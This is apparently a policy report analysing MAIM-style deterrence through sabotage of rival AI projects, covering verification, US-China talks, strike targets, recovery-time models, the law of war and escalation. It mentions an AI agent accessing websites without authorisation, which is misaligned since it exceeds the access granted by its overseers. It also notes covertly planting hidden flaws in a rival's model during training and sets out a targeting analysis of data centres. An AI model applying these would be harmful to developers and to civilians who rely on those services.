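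Better spying is also dangerous, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's projects. The projects would need security that stops terrorists but not foreign governments, and a company would struggle to keep its security at that level even if it wanted to.

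### Lessons from the nuclear test ban

Agreed inspections could reduce the need for spying, but they have caused disputes before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection could settle which it was, but it also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than findings from seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

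*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that nuclear test bans now rely on an international network of about 300 sensor stations, which detect sound waves and particles in the air. AI training produces no signal as distinctive as these. From outside, a data centre that is training a dangerous model looks much like one that is serving customers.

To learn more, inspectors would need information that the developer wants to keep secret. Daley draws on research contrasting missile silos, which are large and hard to mistake for anything else, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between. Records of chips and network traffic could show whether a run stayed below the limit, but they could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do military work.

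Improved technology can make this worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) found that research on emerging technology and verification had concentrated almost entirely on transparency and neglected the added security risks. Daley applies the point to AI, which might infer a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking reports, or extract secrets from old data years later. A state that fears this will share less information. The other side then becomes less certain and demands more access, which increases the first state's fear.

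Opponents of an agreement can treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a decisive argument against it. During the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state might muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden training runs.

He proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collect. He also wants the two countries to test such systems together before they fix their negotiating positions. A group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. An AI agreement would need results much sooner, and it would have to detect a violation during training, because a warning comes too late once the developer has trained and copied the model.

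Daley's agreement also conflicts with MAIM on a more basic point. He expects states to accept monitoring only if none of them believes that a temporary lead would bring lasting dominance, since a leader that expected dominance would not want to give its rivals warning. MAIM assumes that states do believe this. Monitoring is therefore easiest to agree on when the case for sabotage is weakest. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to accept monitoring, but this holds only if the leader believes the threat.

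### One trigger for questions and another for sabotage

No single line in the table is both visible and selective, but states could use two. A developer whose training run exceeded an agreed size would only have to declare it and answer questions. States would reserve the threat of sabotage for strong evidence of recursion. If the developer refused to cooperate, states could begin with the milder penalties Daley suggests, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

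The inspection would be the second source in the earlier calculation, and with the same error rates it would raise the chance that an alarm is true from 32% to 81%. Inspectors inside a building are also less likely than a second satellite to repeat the first satellite's mistake. Ordinary developers would have much more reason to comply, because they would be questioned rather than attacked with missiles.

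This arrangement works badly if recursion takes only weeks, because a developer could use up that time arguing about access. Refusing access or negotiation is a reason to investigate further, but it should not trigger an attack on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja are too confident that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions by rejecting negotiation and hardening its project against sabotage. The same data centre might hold trade secrets or conventional military work, and a government with nothing to hide about superintelligence might still keep foreigners out.

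### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is the closest thing to a forum for such a bargain. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had already led a first session that month and that the next was set for 27 November.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, described an ambitious agenda for the November US-China AI talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Bessent's public aims were looser. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides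 to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The best-known result so far concerns military use. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements from the talks do not mention this. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the rule would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The rule would draw the line at how AI is used, and it would raise the same difficulty of checking what a model does inside a command centre.

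Progress on the planned channel for AI incidents is also hard to see. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* still asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be on each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

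All of these triggers come at the end of the table, after an AI system has done something harmful. None would require a company to report that it was automating its research. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and Trump has given mixed signals about whether he wants any limits. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said that he and Xi both want regulations, but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The most useful item on the reported agenda may be agreeing on what counts as a serious loss of control, because the two governments would then share a definition of at least one thing that neither wants the other's AI projects to cause.

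## Which parts of an AI programme could be struck, and how much delay would result?

A state with good evidence that its rival has begun an intelligence recursion still has to choose what to sabotage. How violent an option is on MAIM's escalation ladder is a poor guide to how much delay it would cause. Destroying a huge data centre might delay the rival no more than secretly spoiling one long training run. Neither would matter much if a copy of the finished model already existed elsewhere.

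### Six kinds of strike target

In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy of the University of Maryland and Asmeret Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, mapped the resources a country needs for AI. In their cause-and-effect diagram, demand for AI makes chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers scarce. The shortage prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay that varies by resource. A rival can attack any of these resources.

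The model is qualitative, so it contains no figures for these delays, and it leaves out poisoned training data and tampering with the chip supply. It is most useful for thinking about bottlenecks. Suppose a country has enough chips for 120 units of compute but enough electricity for only 100. Destroying a sixth of the chips would not reduce its compute, but cutting off a sixth of the electricity would reduce it by a sixth. So an attacker needs to know which resource is scarcest, which is harder to observe from outside than the data centres themselves.

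| Strike target | Can outsiders find it? | Concentration | Time to replace | Harm to civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | Yes | A few very large sites and many smaller ones | Up to two years for a large new site | Staff on site, and everyone who relies on its services |
| Power and cooling | Mostly | A few supplies per site | Days to years, depending on the part | High if homes share the supply |
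| Chip factories | Yes | Very high for the most advanced chips | Years | High, because many industries need chips |
| Model weights | Rarely | None, once copies exist | Hours, from a copy | Low |
| Training data | Partly | Low | Short from a clean copy, longer if nobody notices the damage | Low |
| Staff | Yes | A small group with rare skills | Years | Death or injury |

An attack on power or cooling can stop a data centre without destroying the chips, which are the most expensive part. But the largest sites can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average, and a power station that supplies one may also supply a city.

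Covert sabotage of a training run does the least collateral damage and can delay a developer by months. Clancy and Naugle list training times for 13 notable models from 2025. The median was 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, and the longest was 135 days. A developer that discovered only at the end that such a run was worthless would lose two to four and a half months. But developers monitor their runs and save their progress regularly, so most would find a fault sooner and lose less time.

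The most skilled staff are the hardest to replace. Clancy and Naugle note that so few people can design and train frontier models that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. These offers also suggest that hiring a rival's researchers could be a much less ugly alternative to attacking them.

### A few large sites and many smaller ones

Developers prefer to train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow the exchange. This has led to a few very large sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in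 Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Nobody can hide a data centre this large. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studies such sites using satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A government with its own spy satellites should do better, but finding a site doesn't reveal what its computers are being used for.

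Destroying Colossus 2, the site with the most computing capacity in the world, would remove about a twentieth of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. In June, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July, and its *Largest AI Data Center* puts those worldwide sales at the equivalent of 20.2 million. By September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites that together held about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*, so an attacker that destroyed all 86 would leave more than half of the total intact.

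A single developer is more exposed than a whole country. Epoch AI's June table lists four sites whose only user is Anthropic, and Epoch projects that one of them, New Carlisle, will have about 46% of their combined capacity this autumn. New Carlisle's share of all Anthropic's compute is probably lower, because the company also uses shared sites and the table is incomplete. China's visible sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so an American attacker would gain less from each missile.

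Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Clancy and Naugle cite Epoch AI estimates that a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations, and that a network of sites drawing 2 to 45 gigawatts in total could support 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰. The ranges largely overlap, and the network's upper limit is almost seven times higher, so dispersal need not restrict the size of a model. The sites need fast links between them, and those links are also targets. But a developer with ten equal sites loses only a tenth of its capacity when one is destroyed.

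### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the handful of companies that run data centres on the largest scale.

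AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline. About 60 services were down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and the disruption reached banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. The strikes broke walls, cut the power and started fires, and the water used on the fires did further damage.

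A second Bahraini zone then failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). After six months, more than 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored only five in each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*.

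These strikes are good evidence that cheap drones can put a data centre out of action for a long time without flattening it. They also exposed a weakness in the usual backup, which relies on multiple availability zones. This protects customers against accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several. Customers who kept copies in another part of the world did much better, and AWS said most had already moved their work before it declared the losses permanent.

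The outage is weaker evidence of how long a frontier site would take to recover. The war was still going on, and Iran later hit the Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Amazon had little reason to rush expensive new equipment to sites that might be attacked again. The damaged sites were also ordinary cloud facilities, much smaller than the largest AI data centres, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them. All of them were within about 200 miles of Iran, whose drones could not reach a data centre in Indiana.

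Iran was retaliating for an earlier attack, not trying to slow AI down, and the United States and Israel kept fighting. The strikes may instead affect AI by discouraging investment. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by the *Journal*, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two frightens off the others. At the time of the report, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned site in Abu Dhabi. But not every company has been deterred. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

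### How much time a strike would buy

Suppose that a state's compute grows by a factor g each year, and that an attack destroys a share x of it. If growth resumes at once, at the old rate but from the lower base, the number of years needed to regain the original level is

T = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln g

With an annual growth factor (g) of 2.5, losing half of the compute delays the programme by about 9 months, and losing 90% delays it by about 30 months. Losing one site in ten delays it by about 6 weeks.

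The growth rate is plausible. Clancy and Naugle quote growth of 2.4 to 3.0 times a year in the hardware used for large training runs. The record for a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI, or about 3.3 times a year. A rival that had been growing faster would recover sooner, so at that rate the two losses would delay it by 7 and 23 months.

The assumption about what happens after the attack is much shakier. Growth from a lower base means that chip deliveries fall in proportion to the compute destroyed, and there is no obvious reason why they should. The factories that make the chips are somewhere else. A state whose compute grows 2.5 times a year does not yet have 60% of the chips it will own in twelve months, so a strike on its data centres today cannot destroy them. If those deliveries arrive on schedule, the recovery time is only

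T = ln(1 + x) / ln g

which gives 5 months for a loss of half and 8 months for a loss of 90%.

| What happens after the attack | Half lost | 90% lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth resumes at once from the lower base | 9 months | 30 months |
| The same, but after a six-month halt | 15 months | 36 months |
| Chips arrive as already planned | 5 months | 8 months |
| Growth resumes from the lower base, and better methods halve the compute needed each year | 5 months | 17 months |
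| Growth resumes from the lower base, and the state moves all surviving compute to training, which used 70% before | 4 months | 25 months |

For a strike on data centres alone, the third row seems the most realistic, at least for the United States. If the world's stock of AI chips is also growing 2.5-fold a year, replacing Colossus 2's chips would take two to three weeks of global production. In an emergency, a government could have its orders filled first. New chips need buildings with power, but buildings are already planned for the chips on order. Frightened investors or a shortage of electrical equipment could lengthen the delay.

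Delaney's estimate that MAIM would operate depended on China being able to delay American AI by at least six months. If chips keep arriving, an attack would have to destroy about 58% of all American AI compute to cause that delay, which would mean destroying far more than one or two giant sites. A state that lost half of its compute would be about three months behind its old schedule after one year, but about one month behind after two. To hold the rival back for longer, the attacker would have to keep striking new sites as they opened.

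A different kind of attack, on the supply of chips, could lengthen the delay from months to years. Hendrycks and colleagues call Taiwan central to AI chip production. If its factories stopped, compute would hardly grow, and a programme that had lost half its compute might not recover until someone built new factories. The shortage would affect everyone who buys those chips, including the attacker's allies. American export controls already limit the chips China can buy, so its recovery would depend much more on its own factories. Losing the same share of its compute would therefore probably set it back for longer.

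The fifth row shows whom a strike might harm. The 70% figure for training comes from Clancy and Naugle, who expect it to fall as more compute goes to serving customers. A government that put its AI project first could take computers from hospitals and businesses to keep the training going. If training had used only 40% of the state's compute before the attack, the state could lose half of its compute and still have more for training than before, provided that the remaining chips were suitable.

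None of these rows is a forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how long it takes to build an AI data centre, or to produce chips at home, among its open research questions. An attacker would also need to know the rival's stockpiles and outstanding orders, which are much harder to observe than a data centre.

### What would survive

A rival's trained models make it dangerous, as well as its compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If the developer keeps copies in several places, missiles can't be relied on to destroy them all. Developers can also save copies during training, so one whose data centre burns down a week before the end of a run can resume elsewhere from the last copy, as long as it has enough spare chips.

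Repeating a leading training run takes fewer chips than the largest sites hold. The largest 2025 run in Clancy and Naugle's data used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. They assume that a training chip delivers about 8% of its theoretical speed, or 0.32 quadrillion operations a second for an H100. At that rate, 100,000 H100s could repeat the run in about six months. If an attack left a tenth of one leading site working, the rival might be unable to reach next year's frontier but could still rebuild last year's models.

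Theft and publication reduce the gain from a strike even further. Open-weight models are only about seven months behind in AISI's hacking test, so a state that lost every copy of its own best model could download a fair substitute, unless the attack had also stopped the people who publish such models. Strikes on data centres also don't disable systems already in the field, such as drones that carry their own recognition software.

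The best target for a strike depends on how capable the AI is. Narrow military software takes little compute to train, so an attacker would usually do better to hit the factory that makes the drones it controls. General frontier models depend on large data centres during training, but much less once copies exist. Data centres become valuable targets again in an intelligence recursion, when AI does the research to improve AI. If 10,000 copies of a model are doing that research in one data centre, they need its chips constantly, and a power failure stops them all. Human researchers matter less as targets at that stage. The data centre may not stay a valuable target for long, because the copies might find methods that need far fewer chips. A completed superintelligence would be even harder to stop, since its owner could use it to plan the recovery from a strike and could run it anywhere with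 enough compute.

### Hardening, burial and dispersal

In May 2025 the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. After Iranian attacks, it will now probably build a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and sites underground or inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

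Each of these measures works against only some weapons. Concrete and interceptors may be enough against a drone like the one that hit Amazon, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no above-ground data centre can currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Dispersal helps against both because it forces the attacker to hit more places, and it costs comparatively little if the sites don't have to work together on one training run.

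Building a datacentre underground gives the best protection against missiles but takes too long for a state in an AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that its total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The largest surface sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an underground equivalent might take five to ten years, opening between 2031 and 2036 if begun now. If it were designed for the power of today's largest site, it would already be less than half the size of the one Microsoft expects to finish in 2028, and a cavern full of cooling pipes is very difficult to enlarge. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. A smaller bunker for storing model weights, or for running a finished model, is much more practical.

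The Emirati plans show how hard it would be to persuade states to leave their data centres unhardened, as MAIM's proposers want. Like every other state that fears a conventional war, the UAE has an ordinary reason to protect expensive buildings from a neighbour's drones. Estimates of the cost of a one-gigawatt site range from $30 billion to more than $50 billion, and a government would struggle to convince investors that such a site should be left undefended on principle.

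### Guarding the weights while leaving the power supply exposed

An AI project could be safe from thieves and still open to sabotage, as MAIM needs it to be, because theft and sabotage don't always require the same access. Stealing a model means getting at its weights, but a saboteur may only need to stop the computers, whose power supply and cooling lie partly outside the most heavily guarded systems. For example, a developer with excellent security around its weights could still depend on a vulnerable substation.

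But this leaves only the more visible and violent kinds of sabotage possible. Covertly spoiling a training run requires access to the developer's data, software or staff, and anyone with that access may also be able to steal the weights. It would still be a mistake to leave the weights exposed to keep covert sabotage possible, because a criminal who copies them has them permanently, while sabotage might delay the programme by a few months.

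### Data centres and the law of war

The United Nations Charter permits a state to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the approval of the Security Council. Bombing a rival's data centre in peacetime would therefore almost certainly be illegal, unless states came to accept Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a bid for dominance is an act of war.

Once a war begins, the law of armed conflict limits what each side may attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol. The United States uses a similar definition but reads it more broadly, to include industries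 that sustain a war effort.

A commercial data centre can meet this definition if armed forces use it. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*, but it has not disclosed whether the Iranian strikes affected its operations. It is not publicly known whether any military work ran in the damaged buildings, so it is hard to say whether they were lawful targets.

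Even a lawful target is protected from some attacks. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions, such as choosing a less destructive method when one would work. For example, cutting off a military customer's access, if possible, would be preferable to burning down a building that also serves banks. Deaths and wrecked buildings clearly count as civilian harm, but lawyers disagree about whether a bank's lost records or a week without payments count as damage to civilian objects.

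A frontier training run does not easily fit the definition of a military objective in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The definition covers an object's intended future use, so a state need not wait until a weapon is ready. But the attack must offer a definite military advantage, and the advantage is only speculative if the target is a commercial model that may one day help to design weapons. A military project at its own site, with no other customers, would be a much clearer case. Some other targets have stronger protection. Researchers in a company laboratory are civilians, whom nobody may attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The protocol also gives special protection to nuclear power stations, which some technology companies want as a source of electricity.

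Building data centres in remote places, as MAIM's proposers suggest, would make a strike easier to defend as proportionate, but it would not protect people elsewhere who depend on the servers. When the Amazon sites failed, customers lost access to their banking apps even if they lived far from the fire.

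## Would a threat to sabotage AI be believed, and could the conflict be contained?

A state would struggle to convincingly threaten a peacetime strike that is almost certainly illegal and might delay a rival by only a few months. The last four conditions on MIRI's checklist are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to, that the threatened consequences are severe enough, and that the rival is responsive to them. MAIM has trouble with all four, and steps that help with one often make another harder to meet.

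### Can sabotage make a project fail?

A great power could certainly damage a rival's AI project, but deterrence by denial requires the developer to expect the project to fail. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and that MAIM lacks or may lack. One is that nuclear retaliation is almost certain to devastate its target. Sabotage of a frontier AI project is still theoretical, and a developer that loses a data centre can rebuild it or train its models elsewhere. Another is mutual understanding. A would-be nuclear attacker knows to expect retaliation, whereas governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules.

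David Abecassis, who wrote the checklist, doubts that malware could destroy enough hardware. He says Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips come in different types, and different organisations run them, so an attacker would struggle to hit them all at once. Operators who noticed the malware spreading could turn off the power.

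Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's AI projects are very vulnerable to sabotage. Most laboratories have lax security, powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and a developer that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. This is a good argument that sabotage would damage a project, but it doesn't show that the developer should expect to lose the race, since a project that finishes a year late may still finish first.

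Delaney suggests that China could sabotage an American model without delaying its development. It could insert hidden flaws during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then not dare to use the model in weapons or military planning, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. But such a claim is easy to make, so Washington might dismiss it. A state that wanted to be believed would probably have to reveal some of its access, which the developer could then remove.

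### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility is that the developer's government can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering a cyber attack on an American AI project would have to take that into account, and a missile attack would be riskier still. They might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

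Wildeford and Delaney sketch a policy that would exploit this, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and conceal their progress. They call the policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on its data centres, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. China would therefore probably prepare to sabotage American AI. But whether its leaders would order the attack depends on what they expect the United States to do next.

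Let e be the chance that the sabotage works, and D what the saboteur expects to lose if the rival's project succeeds. Let x be the chance that the sabotage causes a major war, and N the loss in such a war. Sabotage is worth attempting if

eD > xN

If D is 100, N is 500 and e is 80%, the saboteur should act as long as it thinks the chance of war is below 16%. If an American promise to retaliate raises that estimate from 10% to 30%, the saboteur does better to hold back, even though it will then almost certainly lose 100.

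The United States would gain less from threatening to retaliate only against Chinese AI, because a state that is losing the race might accept losing its own AI projects if it could sabotage its rival's more advanced ones. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this objection to retaliation in kind in their 2025 critique of MAIM, but here it supports MAIM, because a developer has to threaten something much more dangerous to protect its project.

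### Preventive war between nuclear powers

The inequality depends heavily on D, the loss a state expects if its rival succeeds. Expecting such a loss is the usual motive for preventive war. Two chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, examine whether AI would give states this motive. RAND published the volume with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

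Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a state with a motive to attack will do so only if deterrence fails, which means its leaders must decide that an attack is worth the risks. In Mueller's account, leaders might attack because they thought losing the race would threaten their state's survival. A state that had already built AGI might also attack to preserve its lead. But China might instead choose to be a fast follower, letting American companies pioneer the technology, stealing what it could, and trying to put it to better use. Attacking those companies would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

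The political scientist James Fearon questions the motive for sabotage. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its armed forces and economy compared with its rivals'. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has not forced it to give up those weapons, despite having more warheads, tanks and wealth. Fearon concludes that an economic boom driven by AGI would not allow the United States to conquer China, or give it much power to coerce China over vital interests.

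Fearon is also impatient with what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. For any proposed defence against AGI, somebody can imagine an AGI that defeats it. For example, if AGI made missile defence perfect, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon thinks only something like near-universal mind control would reliably defeat all such countermeasures.

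If he is right, D is much smaller than MAIM's proposers think. Lowering it from 100 to 20 in the example reduces the acceptable chance of war from 16% to about 3%. Sabotage would then be less necessary, and a threat of it less believable.

However, leaders act on their own estimate of D, which may be wrong. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate AGI's military potential while the country leads the race and its rival feels insecure. This will be difficult, because AI companies have a financial incentive to make large claims and have much more influence than the government over what people believe.

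Fearon also explains why nuclear powers can still fight. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its conventional strength. This is one of the better arguments for MAIM. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it has more at stake than a rival that merely wants to finish first, so it might accept more risk and prevail. But if the rival also thinks its survival depends on finishing first, both may keep raising the risk of nuclear war.

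### How much punishment would be enough?

Rehman and colleagues objected that sabotage takes away only what a developer would also lose by stopping. If they are right, a state may need to threaten further punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined rival, but a simple model shows what would be needed to stop one altogether.

Let B be the value of winning the race, K the resources wasted if sabotage succeeds, and P any further punishment that accompanies the sabotage. Let F be the cost of falling behind, which the state suffers if it stays out of the race and also if its project fails. The state stays out if the probability of successful sabotage, s, satisfies

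s > (B + F) / (B + F + K + P)

With B at 100, K at 10 and everything else at zero, this gives the 91% threshold found earlier for sabotage alone. Adding a punishment of 90 changes the threshold substantially.

| | Sabotage alone | Sabotage with a punishment of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling behind costs nothing | 91% | 50% |
| Falling behind costs 50 | 94% | 60% |

Fear of falling behind raises both thresholds, because staying out no longer feels safe.

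The rival's estimate of s combines its view of the threatening state's will with its view of that state's ability. If w is the chance that the state acts and e is the chance that its sabotage then works,

s = we

Suppose e is 80%. Sabotage alone can't deter the rival, because s would be only 80% even if the state were certain to act. With an added punishment of 90, a rival that loses nothing by falling behind is deterred only if it thinks the state is at least 63% likely to act. If the rival would lose 50 by falling behind, that threshold rises to 75%.

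Threatening a harsher punishment can weaken deterrence. Carrying it out usually hurts the threatening state more, because it invites harsher retaliation, so the rival may be less likely to believe the threat. Suppose a rival sees a 70% chance that the state would sabotage its data centres and impose a punishment of 90. The probability of successful sabotage is then 56%, above the 50% needed to deter the rival. If the state doubles the punishment by also threatening the rival's power grid, the threshold falls to 34%. But if the rival sees only a 40% chance of such an attack, the probability of successful sabotage falls to 32%, and the larger threat fails to deter it.

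This problem applies less to nuclear threats because, as Mueller notes, leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. In the model, with a punishment of 5,000, a chance of about 2.4% that the state would act is enough to deter. But a government that threatened nuclear war over a data centre would expose its own cities to retaliation, and would also have to persuade its rival that the threat covered AI projects and not ordinary computing.

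The model applies the punishment only when sabotage succeeds. If punishment followed every sabotage attempt, a willingness of 56% would be enough to keep the rival out, rather than 63%. That improvement is doubtful, because a rival whose superintelligence survived the attack might soon be too powerful to punish.

The model also treats winning as purely beneficial. In a mathematical model published by RAND, states weigh the benefits of reaching AGI first against risks such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. If we add to the example a 30% chance that the winner loses control of its system and suffers a loss of 100, winning is worth only 40 on average. If falling behind does no harm, the thresholds then drop to 80% for sabotage alone and 29% with the punishment. Persuading a rival that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner could therefore deter it more than a moderate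 improvement in missiles or hacking.

### Governments that may not respond to costs

The last condition requires the rival's leaders to respond to expected gains and losses, and caution could make them easier to deter than they are in the model. At an 80% chance of successful sabotage, racing is still worth 12 on average without added punishment, but cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that fails four times in five. Abecassis allows for this risk aversion. He also warns that fear or ambition could lead governments to accept risks they would normally avoid, and that deep uncertainty about AI could encourage either caution or worst-case thinking.

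Private companies, not governments, are building the most advanced American models, which also complicates deterrence. Abecassis thinks a government might let them continue because it fears losing the lead if it interferes. A threat to bomb a port gives a company with no business there little reason to stop, unless the government orders it to. Delaney expects Washington to take more control if China starts attacking, but deterrence is supposed to work before then.

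Domestic politics could distort a president's response to a threat. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Americans might see a negotiated slowdown as giving in to blackmail, which could stop a president from agreeing to one even if it was in the country's interest. Opposition to war could also push a president into a settlement that was not in the country's interest. The United States might also mistake a real threat for a bluff. Delaney mentions China's history of issuing "final warnings" that came to nothing.

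Governments might also fail to recognise the danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state would need to be very confident that AI was about to give its rival dominance before it risked a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. Delaney is less sure about China, where more of the influential people doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China may make no threat until it is too late.

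Hendrycks and Khoja also do not believe that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it anticipated a strong response. There is some historical support for this view. Mueller observes that states have always had plenty of reasons to hate each other, yet wars between them are rare. But when major wars do happen, he says, it is usually in large part because clever leaders made poor decisions with reasonably good information, so better warnings would not have prevented those wars.

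### Climbing the escalation ladder

MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to contain a conflict by giving the developer a chance to stop before anyone launches a missile. Abecassis and Delaney both accept that gradual escalation could also make the threat more believable.

The risk of wider hostilities depends on how often each step leads to the next. Covert sabotage is three rungs below wider hostilities on MAIM's ladder. If each rung has a 30% chance of leading to the next, about 3% of conflicts that begin with covert sabotage end in wider hostilities. If the chance is 60%, about 22% do. The chance would probably grow as the conflict went on, because each attack gives the victim more to avenge. Slow escalation also gives the developer time to copy its model weights and disperse its chips, so a state that wants its sabotage to succeed has good reason to skip the lower rungs. Skipping them would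 remove the warnings that were supposed to contain the conflict.

The mildest attacks are hard to deter even when the attacker can be identified. According to Mueller, defences discourage attackers only if they have much to lose by trying, because an attempt that risks little is worth making even at poor odds. But attacks small enough to hide usually achieve less.

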